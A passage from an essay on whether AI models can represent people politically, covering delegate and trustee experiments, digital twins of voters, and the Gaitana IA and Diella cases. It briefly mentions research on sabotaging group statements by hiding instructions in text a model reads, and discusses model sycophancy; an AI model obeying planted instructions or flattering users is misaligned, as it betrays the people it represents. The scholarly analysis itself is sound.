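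Appealing to objective interests is dangerous because someone who claims to know people's interests better than they do can discount whatever they say, including their objections to being represented in this way. The claim is then checked only by the claimant's own confidence. Cohen retells Karl Marx's account of the French smallholding peasants, who in Marx's view shared an interest with the urban workers but elected Louis Bonaparte president in 1848. Marx concluded that the peasants could not represent themselves and that someone else had to represent them.

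Checking whether a representative serves people's objective interests would require an agreed way to identify them. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin never adequately explained how to do this. The current edition reports that researchers still have no shared definition they could turn into a measurement. Political scientists therefore mostly set interests aside and compared what representatives do with what citizens say they want.

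Preferences are easier to record than interests, but how well a legislature appears to follow them depends on the measure. Matsusaka (2025) compared two common ones. Congruence is agreement between legislators' votes and citizens' preferences, and the responsiveness coefficient is how strongly votes vary with opinion from place to place. If support for a law ranges from 55% to 95% across ten districts and all ten members vote for it, each agrees with the majority at home, but responsiveness is zero because their votes don't vary with opinion. If the members from the five districts with the least support vote against it, responsiveness rises, even though those five have voted against the majorities in their districts. Matsusaka found the same problem in real votes. When he compared groups of legislators, such as men and women, the coefficient sometimes identified the more congruent group,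 sometimes had no relation to congruence and sometimes identified the less congruent group.

In research on AI representatives, developers have also mostly settled for testing the model as a delegate. They ask it to predict what a person would say or choose, then count how often its predictions match what the person did say.

### A stand-in that leaves the outcome unchanged

The case for the delegate is good. The people it represents know what they want, so they can catch its mistakes by comparing that with what the model did in their name. A delegate also doesn't need a theory of the good life, and its developers don't need to take a view on subjects such as ageing parents.

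What exactly would it have to get right? An exact copy of a person would use the same words in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues, in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this standard is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because much of what a person says, such as their turns of phrase, has no effect on a decision. It is too weak because a decision may take several rounds, and small errors in one round can grow in the next. They propose to judge a digital representative by what happens to the participants when it takes someone's place. In slightly simplified notation, their measure is

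$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; L\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how the people themselves would behave, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the group behaves once models replace some or all of them. The decision procedure is $\tau$, an outcome is $\omega$, and $Q$ gives each participant's benefit from an outcome. $L$ measures the gap between the average benefits under $\pi^*$ and those under $\tilde\pi$, and the maximum is the widest such gap across decision procedures and ways of scoring benefits. A perfect representative has a gap of zero. The model may speak quite differently from the person, as long as it serves the person's interests equally well.

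This is a substantive standard, unlike the distances between response distributions. Its weakness is that it depends on the procedure. If a procedure ignores what someone says, a careless stand-in and a careful one lead to the same outcome, and both count as perfect representatives of that person.

The weakness showed up in the experiment. The data came from 2,290 people in the UK, who discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. The team then trained two models, one with a billion adjustable numbers and one with 30 billion, to write the critiques in place of the participants, and tested them on 462 people whose data it had left out of training. In one example about a wealth tax, a participant wrote that he agreed with some tax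 but a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad. The larger trained model agreed with the draft and added that the tax should not be so severe that people leave. The smaller one only praised the draft for capturing the nuances.

Replacing people with untrained models markedly lowered the estimated benefits of the final statement, while replacing them with trained models had little or no effect. But when the team replaced only one member of a group and used a second language model to compare the final statements, the scores differed little between good and bad stand-ins. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the drafting model tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest. A poor stand-in for a participant with an unusual view could therefore have left the score unchanged, even though such a participant has the most to lose from a bad representative.

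The experiment covered only the critiques, since people still wrote the opening opinions. The estimated benefits came from a model trained to predict agreement. The team presented the work in 2023, using models that are now several generations old. They intended it for simulating decision procedures before people use them, and explicitly did not recommend the models as substitutes for accountable humans.

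### Digital twins of voters

Other proposals do involve real decisions. In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a digital twin, a personal model that predicts the citizen's choices and could take part in many more decisions than the citizen has time for. In *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi 2025), the twin becomes a political delegate that reads every bill and votes on it as its owner would, while the owner decides how much freedom to give it and when to step in. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, and assumes that developers will first have solved the problems of bias and error. Solving them would not settle whether such proxies should vote at all. Lavi worries that, even then, people who only have to state opinions, with no responsibility for the consequences, may state irresponsible ones.

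The October 2026 thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, contains evidence on how often they would. One chapter, which he first published with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024, reports the Brazilian election project that Lazar and Manuali describe. The researchers took 67 proposals from the programmes of the presidential candidates Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of them on a website. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had the models predict the choices of the other half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came next with 70.4%.

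The researchers also compared the models with a simple rule under which left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule cannot predict choices between two proposals by the same candidate, but the models did so with 65% to 77% accuracy. So the models captured something about people's wishes beyond whether they were left-wing or conservative.

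A delegate with 76.68% accuracy, however, would get almost one choice in four wrong. The models knew only a volunteer's demographic details and declared political leaning, so two people with the same details would get the same twin. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and college-educated people better than those without a college education. If these twins voted, they would misrepresent some groups more than others. Some of the models also changed their prediction in more than 30% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

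The twins were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. Individual errors can cancel out in a total, so a set of twins can forecast a population's choices fairly well while misrepresenting many of its members. Those errors matter less to a government that wants a forecast than to a citizen whose twin votes against their wishes.

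The thesis also describes twins of Swiss political parties. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors built a model of each lawmaker from parliamentary records for 2003 to 2023 and had the models from the same party deliberate. They then tested the resulting statements on twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The statements often covered more of the views inside a party than its official communications did, mainly for left-wing and centre-leaning parties. Because the twins are based on lawmakers' recorded actions, which party discipline may have shaped, they can inherit any gap between what lawmakers wanted and how they voted. Another chapter deals with how someone can sabotage a group's statement, pushing it towards one side by hiding instructions in the text a model reads. A delegate that does whatever it reads is an easy target.

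### An experiment with trustees

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what changes when a model has to work out what is good for a voter instead of predicting their vote. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). They chose ten policies on which experts have no settled view, including the minimum wage, abortion and universal healthcare, and five on which experts largely agree: genetically modified food, vaccination, free trade, water fluoridation and carbon emissions. Each policy also appeared in a reversed version, so a consistent voter who said yes to one should say no to the other.

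As delegates, four models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good it would be for that person, from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed. In one version of the test, the models gave a score for each of six five-year periods, and the team combined the scores with a standard formula from economics:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t} u_t$$

The score for period $t$ is $u_t$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If $\alpha$ is 1, all thirty years count equally. If it is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before. The trustee votes yes if the total for passing is higher than the total for failing.

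Suppose the woman of fifty has children. The support law costs her money now and helps her when she is old, so a model might score passing the law at 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 80, and rejecting it at 60, 55, 50, 50, 40 and 40. With $\alpha$ at 1, the totals are 340 for passing and 295 for rejecting, so her trustee votes yes. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, they are 77.5 and 110, so it votes no.

In another version, the models gave only a short-term and a long-term score, which the team combined as a weighted average. One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. For her, Claude Sonnet scored universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its absence at 75 and 50. With equal weights, both options come to 62.5, so her trustee votes for universal healthcare if the long term gets any more weight than the short term, and against it if it gets any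 less. Maria's biography doesn't determine the weights, so whoever sets them decides how her trustee votes.

The team also asked each model, without any biography, whether it would support each policy itself. They called the answer the model's default and counted how often the votes on contested policies matched it:

| Share of votes on contested policies that match the model's default | Delegate | Trustee, long-term weighting |
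|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | nearly 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Profiles with incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Profiles with incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On the policies with an expert consensus, trustees also moved towards the experts. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Among Republican profiles, agreement with the experts across the five policies rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini was an exception and agreed with the experts slightly less often as a trustee. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees give better-informed votes on questions with settled knowledge but more biased votes on other questions.

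The experiment has serious limits. It involved no real voters, so nobody could confirm that the delegates predicted voters' wishes or that the trustees served their interests. GPT-4o may also have written caricatures. If its Republicans hold every typical Republican view, the 19% figure is too low and the rise to 62% looks steeper than it would among real people. The experiment also uses expert consensus as a proxy for the quality of a decision, covers only American policies, and tests four models that newer ones have superseded.

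### Whose judgement a trustee uses

The results on expert consensus don't show whether these trustees serve the voter's interests or vote on assumptions from their developers' training. The models' defaults already agreed with the experts in 39 of 40 cases, counting each model and each wording separately. A trustee would therefore have moved towards the experts whether it reasoned well about the voter or fell back on its default.

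The results on contested policies are not conclusive either. Universal healthcare, state pensions and a higher minimum wage would bring direct material benefits to many people on low incomes. A trustee that judged their interests correctly would support these policies more often than its delegate did, but the models' defaults mostly favour them too. One profile describes Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a state pension because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 for having no pension. She would probably be better off with the money. But the trustee's reasoning left out who would pay for the pension and gave no weight to her belief that people should provide for themselves. If living by her principles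 is part of a good life for Margaret, the trustee misjudged her interests in favour of a policy the model supports by default.

Another possible explanation, besides a developer's assumptions, is that some trustees tended to say yes to whatever was proposed. The full results, which include the reversed wordings, suggest this. As trustees, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku both voted to allow genetically modified food for practically every profile, but they also voted to ban it for 97% and 86% of profiles respectively, and nobody's interests require both. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini was not capable enough for the task. Claude Sonnet, one of the two larger models, was much more consistent on this policy.

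The minimum wage results better support the case for a trustee. By default, Claude Sonnet opposed an increase, but it also opposed keeping or lowering the current wage. As a trustee it voted for an increase on behalf of 72% of the profiles, up from 64% as a delegate, which moved it away from its default. On the reversed wording it moved towards its default, voting against keeping or lowering the wage for 82% of the profiles, up from 65%. Its votes therefore favoured a higher wage under both wordings, which neither its defaults nor a habit of saying yes would explain. However, the default instruction asked whether a policy would benefit society as a whole, while the trustee instruction asked whether it would benefit one person. A model can consistently think that a higher wage would help most of these hundred people and harm the economy. In Rehfeld's terms, the experiment changed the source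 of judgement but kept the aim on the good of a part of society. It therefore did not test Burke's trustee, who aims at the good of the nation.

The fall among Democrats from 92% to 86% also counts against the idea that trustees simply replaced everyone's view with the default. The gap between the parties narrowed from 73 percentage points to about 24. This could be because people's interests differ less than their politics do, or because the models paid less attention to the biographies once they had to judge for themselves.

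Better experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could change one line of a biography at a time. If a model tracks material interests, changing Margaret's income should often change its vote on pensions, while changing only her party should not. They could also test whether trustees correct the models' defaults on questions where those defaults are known to be wrong. They could compare trustees from developers in different countries, since agreement between models with opposite defaults would be hard to explain by either developer's assumptions. The most direct evidence would come from real people who read the trustee's reasons, learn more about the policy and say, perhaps years later, whether the trustee was right about them. Without such evidence, a developer who claims that a trustee model serves a population's interests is asking for the trust that Burke asked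 of Bristol's voters, but without giving people the voters' power to remove him.

### Frank advice and flattery

There is still a strong case for the trustee, because people have limited time and often don't know what a policy would do to them. A delegate faithfully passes on their mistakes. If most citizens favour the full-cost version of the support law because they have underestimated what care costs, a perfect delegate will help put them in debt.

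Fulay and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model satisfies a user's wish for agreement but neglects the user's interest in accurate information. Burke made a similar point at the end of his speech in Bristol, when he promised his voters respectful frankness and said he would be a faithful friend, since "a flatterer you do not wish for".

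But a delegate can also be frank, since representing people's wishes to others doesn't require distorting what he tells the people themselves. A model could tell a citizen plainly that the full-cost law would ruin her and then, if she still wanted it, argue for it on her behalf. The problem of sycophancy is therefore a good reason for models to give people unwelcome information, but a weaker one for letting models overrule people who have heard it. The case for trustees is strongest when people can't realistically hear the information first, because the decision is urgent or there are too many decisions.

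An AI system could instead act on what people would want if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to think. Fulay and colleagues mention this idea, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) called "extrapolated volition". It still takes its standard from the person, as Barry's definition does, and it explains why the indebted citizens' wish should not bind their representative. But it replaces a wish that anyone can check with a prediction about a hypothetical person. Researchers can test part of that prediction by informing a sample of citizens, giving them time to discuss the law and comparing their conclusions with the model's.

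Developers could also change the assumptions a trustee starts from. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge uses "gyroscopic" to describe representatives who look within themselves for guidance and whom voters choose because they already share the voters' commitments. Such representatives need fewer instructions because their own judgement tends to match what the voters would want. A steered model could work this way if its developers first trained it on the population's values and then let it judge particular laws. Fulay and colleagues did not test this. They gave the models a biography of each voter but did not change the models' defaults.

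Giving a trustee the population's values would answer part of the objection about developers' assumptions. The trustee would still have to estimate what the support law would cost a family over thirty years, and it couldn't get that estimate from survey data on family duty. It would also need a rule for cases in which the law helps parents but hurts their children. If many governments relied on a few companies' models for such judgements, the same mistakes could affect all their populations at once. Fulay and colleagues give this risk, and the power the companies would gain, as reasons for caution about trustees in general. They think people should at least know when a model is acting on its own view of their interests.

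## Standing as a symbol of a people

A country's flag represents its people, in Pitkin's symbolic sense, because they treat it as standing for them. It does not resemble them, and it cannot follow their wishes or look after their interests. A constitutional monarch also represents people symbolically. A king is far richer than the typical citizen, so he does badly by the descriptive standard, and he signs laws he had no part in writing, so he has little chance to do well or badly by the substantive one. He represents the people because they accept him as the embodiment of their country. If they stop, he no longer represents them, even if nothing about him has changed.

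The best argument for wanting a steered model to stand as a symbol of a people is that it could make them feel recognised. Francia Márquez, an Afro-Colombian woman, ran for vice-president of Colombia in 2022. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Francia Márquez give voice to Colombia’s forgotten?* reports that she made Joha Ardila, a Black college student at her closing rally, feel seen, before she had won the office. Speakers of a language that software has never supported may feel something similar when their government launches a model that writes it well. They see an institution treat their language as fit for science and official business, which can matter even to people who never use the model. A symbol can also unite people who disagree. In the invented country, the 70% who favour the support law and the 30% who oppose it can salute the same flag, whereas a response distribution can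 only show that they are divided.

Ardila said she felt seen because Black girls could now grow up thinking about reaching such a position. That reason does not carry over easily to software, though, because a chatbot's role is not one a girl can grow up to hold. She could still grow up to build chatbots, so for this kind of recognition, who made a model may matter more than what its avatar looks like.

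Unlike a flag, a model answers questions, and its answers can alienate some of the people it is supposed to symbolize. Constitutional monarchs keep their standing partly by staying out of politics. The first time the invented country's model expresses strong agreement with the support law, three citizens in ten have a reason to stop regarding it as theirs. Its developers could make it decline every divisive question, but then it would be little use to the officials drafting the law.

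Pitkin's main worry was that a government can manufacture acceptance of a symbol through ceremony, repetition and appeals to emotion, since no fact about the symbol makes it the right or wrong one. Her extreme case was the fascist theory of representation, in which a leader represents the nation because people believe in him, and he makes sure they do. The people then adjust to the leader, and their acceptance mostly reflects how good his propaganda is.

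Defenders of national symbols can reply that every flag had a designer and that schools teach children to respect it. If deliberate design disqualified a symbol, hardly any would be left. A fairer test is whether people can reject the symbol without penalty, and whether they would still accept it if they knew who had made it and why.

### Gaitana IA on the Colombian ballot

In March 2026, an AI avatar called Gaitana IA was on the ballot for the seats in Colombia's Congress that are reserved for Indigenous people. Lozada and Chandran report in *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia* (Rest of World, March 2026) that Carlos Redondo and other members of the Zenú community created it. They named it after a sixteenth-century revolutionary leader and depicted it as a blue-skinned woman who cares about the environment and animal rights. It communicated in Spanish and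 had more than 10,000 users.

Colombian law requires human candidates, so Redondo stood for the Senate and a sociologist from the Emberá Katío people stood for the House of Representatives. Lozada and Chandran call her Alba Rincón, but Acosta (2026) calls her Luz Rincón in *Gaitana IA*. The two candidates appeared on the ballot as "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence.

The project's co-founder, Natalia Aase, told Acosta that media reports of an AI going to Congress were wrong, because humans were leading the project. She described Gaitana as a consensus tool that Zenú people aged 14 to 25 had developed in Coveñas, on the Caribbean coast. In their community, men, women and young people sit around tables to discuss topics like women's health or local fishing, and the team wanted to put this practice online. According to Aase, the system organises what users submit rather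 than generating text as ChatGPT does. It uses a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia's Parliamentary Race* describes how the avatar would have reached a position. If a 200-page bill came before Congress, the system would summarize its key facts in a few simple pictures and send them to the Zenú community. Members would answer yes or no, and the side with more than 50% would decide the vote. According to Acosta, users could also propose topics, and every decision needed approval from at least 100 people.

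The accounts differ on how much freedom the candidates would have had in office and on who would have taken part. Redondo told Lozada and Chandran that he and Rincón would defer to the platform on all legislative matters, which would make them delegates. Aase said that once users had reached a consensus, the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws", which leaves them more freedom. In one account the bills would go to the Zenú, in another they would go to both candidates' communities, and in a third any Colombian citizen could join through a link. The seats, however, are for Indigenous people in general.

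The campaign made several kinds of claim. The name and the blue figure were symbolic, since they linked the candidacy to a history of resistance. The claim that its policies came from the views of more than 10,000 users was descriptive. Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* reports a substantive claim, the promise to return power to the people by voting with the community's majority. Aase's claim that group decisions would prevent corruption was also substantive. The claim to have digitised a Zenú way of reaching consensus is harder to classify. It claims that the procedure resembles the community, but a procedure can be faithful to a community's customs whatever opinions it produces.

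The descriptive claim is weak because people chose to become users and were not sampled from the population. Lozada and Chandran mention concerns about access and bias. An Emberá speaker who knows little Spanish, or a fisherman without a good internet connection, could join a discussion at a table but might never appear among the 10,000. Bias could also enter when the system reduces 200 pages to a few pictures, because whatever the pictures leave out cannot affect the vote. Redondo himself acknowledged that data security and the way the system combined diverse opinions needed improvement. A yes-or-no vote is also a poor substitute for a discussion, since people around a table can change a proposal until more of them can accept it.

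The argument about corruption also has a gap. Aase said nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are, but the community can't check that anonymous people belong to it. The hundred would also be at most 1% of the users.

Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2% of the vote for the Indigenous seat, and did not enter Congress. Acosta takes this to suggest that many people remain sceptical of the digital approach. That may be true, but a voter can choose only one candidate, and someone could be proud of the avatar and still prefer an experienced legislator. Others may not have heard of the avatar or known what "IA" meant. The symbol persuaded very few people to entrust a seat to the project, and the total doesn't show how many of them were Zenú, or Indigenous at all. Because Gaitana lost, nobody could find out whether its representatives would have followed the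 majority.

### Albania's AI minister

Albanians never got to vote on Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's e-Albania portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en*. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as his cabinet's minister for artificial intelligence and promised that public tenders would become completely incorruptible.

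A week later, the avatar appeared on the screens in parliament as a woman in traditional Albanian costume. According to DW, its speech included the lines "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function" and "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". The first line is a request to be judged by the substantive standard, and the second is a claim to a formal position. The costume is symbolic, and it can win goodwill for both without giving evidence for either.

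Diella's formal claim to be a minister is doubtful because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* reports that people therefore view the appointment as symbolic, and Tirana Times reports that the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella. "Symbolic" here means that the title has little legal effect. Pitkin's sense is more demanding because it requires Albanians to accept Diella as standing for them or their state.

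Opposition members of parliament banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote. The 82 members were voting on a whole government programme, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of the avatar.

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face Diella uses, has also objected. She says she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her image and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year, and that nobody told her about the ministerial role. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Bisha sued for €1 million in damages and asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness. By then, strangers had been calling her "Minister Diella" for months. The government says her claim has no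 basis. Mark Marku, a media scholar in Tirana, told Shehu that a person who licenses her image does not also license her beliefs, values or political position. Designers who give a national symbol a living person's face need that person's acceptance as well as the public's.

There is little evidence that Diella has done its job. A December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations, cited by Charter 97, said that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But according to Shehu, it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026, and an IT expert said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described Diella's work on tenders as a plan whose details the government had not fully set out. It is hard to see how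 Diella could have improved decisions in which it had no publicly known part.

By then prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They allege that officials rigged tenders and took kickbacks, some as cash in wine boxes. Nobody had been indicted, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's development. Coverage of Diella's first anniversary, such as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), still dwelt on the irony. A model that matched survey results would still match them just as well if prosecutors charged the people who built it. But a symbol of clean government depends on what people believe about it, so a scandal among its makers can ruin it even if the software played no part.

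Diella still holds its title, but Rama now claims less for it. He told the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and an accountable person behind it. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he described the aim as more accessible services, more transparent procedures and a more accountable state. A chatbot could serve these substantive aims without a costume or a seat in the cabinet.

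Gaitana's makers promised to do what the majority wanted, while Diella's promised decisions free of personal interests. Nasi (2026), in *A Better Democracy or No Democracy?*, studied the campaign websites, official documents and videos of AI candidates, ministers and parties, and found that such projects tend to claim both privileged access to the people's will and technically optimal solutions. A system can't always follow the people's will and choose the best solution, because the majority may want a law that would harm them, as with the full-cost version of the support law. A popular figure in national dress can make this conflict easier to overlook. Nasi also sees some value in these projects because they challenge common assumptions about democracy.

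### What the makers of national and regional models claim

Most national and regional models have no face, and their makers talk mainly about language and culture. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Swiss model Apertus in September 2025 and stressed that its training data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. This is a descriptive claim about the data, not about anyone's opinions. Including Romansh may also be a form of recognition for its speakers. The Swiss team emphasized openness at least as much (the name is Latin for "open"), and anyone can check whether the model is open without asking what the Swiss believe.

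AI Singapore's SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is named for a whole region. Its makers promote it as better at understanding the region's languages and cultures. That is mostly a claim about usefulness, since a model can explain a custom accurately without reflecting the values behind it. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, which coordinates Latam-GPT, says the model lets Latin Americans build their own AI and see their culture reflected in it. The claim about reflecting culture is descriptive. The claim about building their own AI concerns who made the model, and its appeal is largely symbolic. People can take pride in a locally made model even if it matches their opinions badly, and they may not want a foreign model as an emblem even if it matches them well.

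Values come up most directly with ALLaM, a Saudi family of Arabic models. Humain promoted its ALLaM-based chatbot as rooted in Arab and Islamic culture and values. This could mean that the model answers as most Arabs or Muslims would in a survey, or that it follows the teachings they hold up as ideals. The two can differ greatly, because people often honour teachings they don't live by. A model that follows the ideals may be widely accepted as a symbol even if its answers match people's survey responses poorly.

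Durmus and colleagues found, when they translated their survey questions, that fluency in a language does not settle any of these questions about values. A ministry that announces a model in the national language can reasonably claim recognition, but it would need separate evidence to claim that the model reflects the nation's values.

### Measuring acceptance

If acceptance is the standard, somebody has to find out whether people accept the model. Usage is the easiest thing to count, but it is weak evidence of acceptance, because people who need a certificate will use whatever issues it, just as they use banknotes whatever they think of the portrait. Albania's Diella recorded nearly a million interactions and issued more than 36,000 documents within a few months of its launch as a chatbot, according to Citizen Digital's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'*.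 Those users had come to a helpdesk and did not know it would become a minister.

An AI system's usage can far exceed its support. Gaitana had more than 10,000 users but received fewer than 3,000 votes, so even if every vote came from a user, at least seven in ten users did not vote for it. Some users may have been too young to vote, since the project's developers were as young as 14. Prizes are even weaker evidence of public support than usage. Diella won an award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2026, from a field of more than 1,500 entries, but the Albanian public did not judge the award.

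Votes are better evidence that people accept a symbol, because they can reject it. But an election result also reflects views about rival candidates, and a parliamentary vote on a whole programme also reflects views about the rest of the programme. A referendum on the model alone would avoid this problem, though few governments are likely to hold one.

The remaining option is to poll the people whom the model is supposed to represent. The questions need to distinguish between using the model, trusting its answers and regarding it as a symbol of the country, since a person may do any one of these without the others. They also need to distinguish people who accept the model as a symbol from people who have never heard of it. Suppose that 30% of people in the invented country say the model stands for them, 10% say it doesn't and 60% have never heard of it. The government could announce that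 supporters outnumber opponents by three to one, even though 70% of people have not accepted the model.

A poll could also test for manufactured acceptance. Researchers would divide respondents at random and brief one half on who built the model, who paid for it, how it answers divisive questions and what its critics object to. If 60% of the uninformed half accepted the model and only 35% of the informed half did, much of its support would depend on people not knowing these things. If the two figures were close, there would be less reason for Pitkin's worry. The briefing could be propaganda, so the model's supporters and opponents should write it together. In Albania, it would have to mention Bisha's lawsuit and the unfinished plans for tenders. In Colombia, it would have to explain who could be among the hundred people approving a decision.

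## Whether representation needs authorisation and accountability

Suppose such a poll found that nearly everyone in the invented country accepted the model as theirs, including people who knew exactly who had built it. They would still not have appointed it. A woman can like her neighbour, trust her and agree with her about everything, but if the neighbour signs a contract in her name without her permission, it does not bind her, even if the terms are the ones she would have chosen. If she gives a stranger power of attorney, his signature does bind her because she authorised him to act for her, even if he is nothing like her and gets worse terms.

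People who think representation requires authorisation say the same of a population. A model that matches ten million people gives a very good guess at what they would say, but somebody else's guess doesn't commit them to anything. The population also needs to be able to end the arrangement. If the woman could never revoke the power of attorney, she would have given her power away instead of lending it. Similarly, if a population cannot dismiss its model, the model will match them only for as long as whoever controls it wants it to. On this view, a model does not represent people who neither appointed it nor can dismiss it, however well it matches them.

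### Appointment and dismissal

Authorisation must be a deliberate grant of power, such as an election, an appointment or a lottery, so Salkin does not count audience conferral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as explaining oneself from accountability as facing sanctions. A judge who publishes her reasons but holds office for life is accountable to the public mainly in the first sense.

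Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability more strictly, requiring that somebody have the right to hold the powerful to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability always operates after the fact, whereas a check stops an action in advance. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. For the support law, requiring an official to approve whatever the model drafts would be a check, while the power to cancel the developer's contract over a bad draft would be accountability.

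Grant and Keohane describe two models of who should have that right. In the participation model, it belongs to the people affected by the decisions, and in the delegation model, to those who entrusted the power. World Bank officials say that they answer to the states that empowered them, while critics complain that the bank does not answer to the people its policies affect, and both can be right. Similarly, the developer of a national AI model could truthfully call itself accountable because it answers to the ministry that pays it.

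That might be enough if the ministry answers to the public. An ambassador represents her country although no citizen voted for her, because the government can recall her and voters can remove the government. A model that an elected government commissions could have the same indirect authority, so the formal view does not rule out the invented government's announcement. But this requires accountability at every step from the model to the voters. A developer may be able to retrain the model, or change the instructions that precede each question, without telling the ministry. The ministry would not have authorised the changed model, and might not notice the difference.

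### Panels without power

AI companies that have tried to give the public a say have often used representative panels. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argued in 2025 that this approach leaves out most of what democracy is about. As Farrell summarises the argument in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, democracies consist of people struggling over power and resources. Polite discussion will not replace this struggle, but the hope is that democracy can keep it peaceful and make its results fairer. A panel whose conclusions a company can ignore has no part in the struggle, because nobody has to bargain with the panel.

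Farrell also objects to the choice of topics. The OpenAI invitation he criticises included questions such as how a model should handle disputed views, but not who should decide when to release a new model or who should get the money. Similarly, the invented government could convene a panel on how tactfully the model should discuss ageing parents without letting the panel decide whether the ministry should use the model at all.

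This is a good argument against powerless panels but a weaker one against choosing members at random, because a randomly chosen panel that could block the model's release would have something to bargain with. Farrell and Han want more attention to the organised groups that compete for power, but those groups also leave people out. A lottery could still select someone who has little time to join a party or a campaign because she cares for a parent at home.

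### Why the losing side accepts a result

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) judge proposals for AI in politics by six democratic values. Democratic procedures affirm that citizens have equal standing, authorise those who hold power, and let people take part in public life. They also help opponents live together, give people a chance to change their minds, and draw on what many different people know.

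Lazar and Manuali grant that an accurate model of each voter might follow voters' preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. Their main objections apply even if the models predict people's views well. There must still be a rule for turning the predicted views into a decision, and the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. After a majority vote, the losers can see why they lost. If a language model works out a consensus, they cannot inspect or repeat the calculation, or be sure that nobody tampered with it. Handing politics over to software also doesn't make people better citizens. If models replace them in debate, they never have to see a question from an opponent's side, which is one way people change their minds.

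They conclude that models should not be used in formal decisions. They see more promise in informal public debate, where a model could, for example, help citizens who struggle with the national language to find information. Some of their other criticisms are about the models of 2024 and 2025, which summarised long documents poorly. Better models may overcome those criticisms, but better summaries would still not give the losing side a calculation it could check.

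These objections are stronger against some designs than others. If every citizen had a digital twin and officials counted the twins' votes, the count would be as easy to check as any other. Each citizen could also see how her twin had voted and dismiss the twin if she wished. She would have authorised it about as fully as anyone can, so the main objections to twins would be the loss of participation and of contact with opponents. A single model for ten million people is harder to defend, because no individual can dismiss it and nobody can see how it combines their conflicting views.

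### No single answer to what people want

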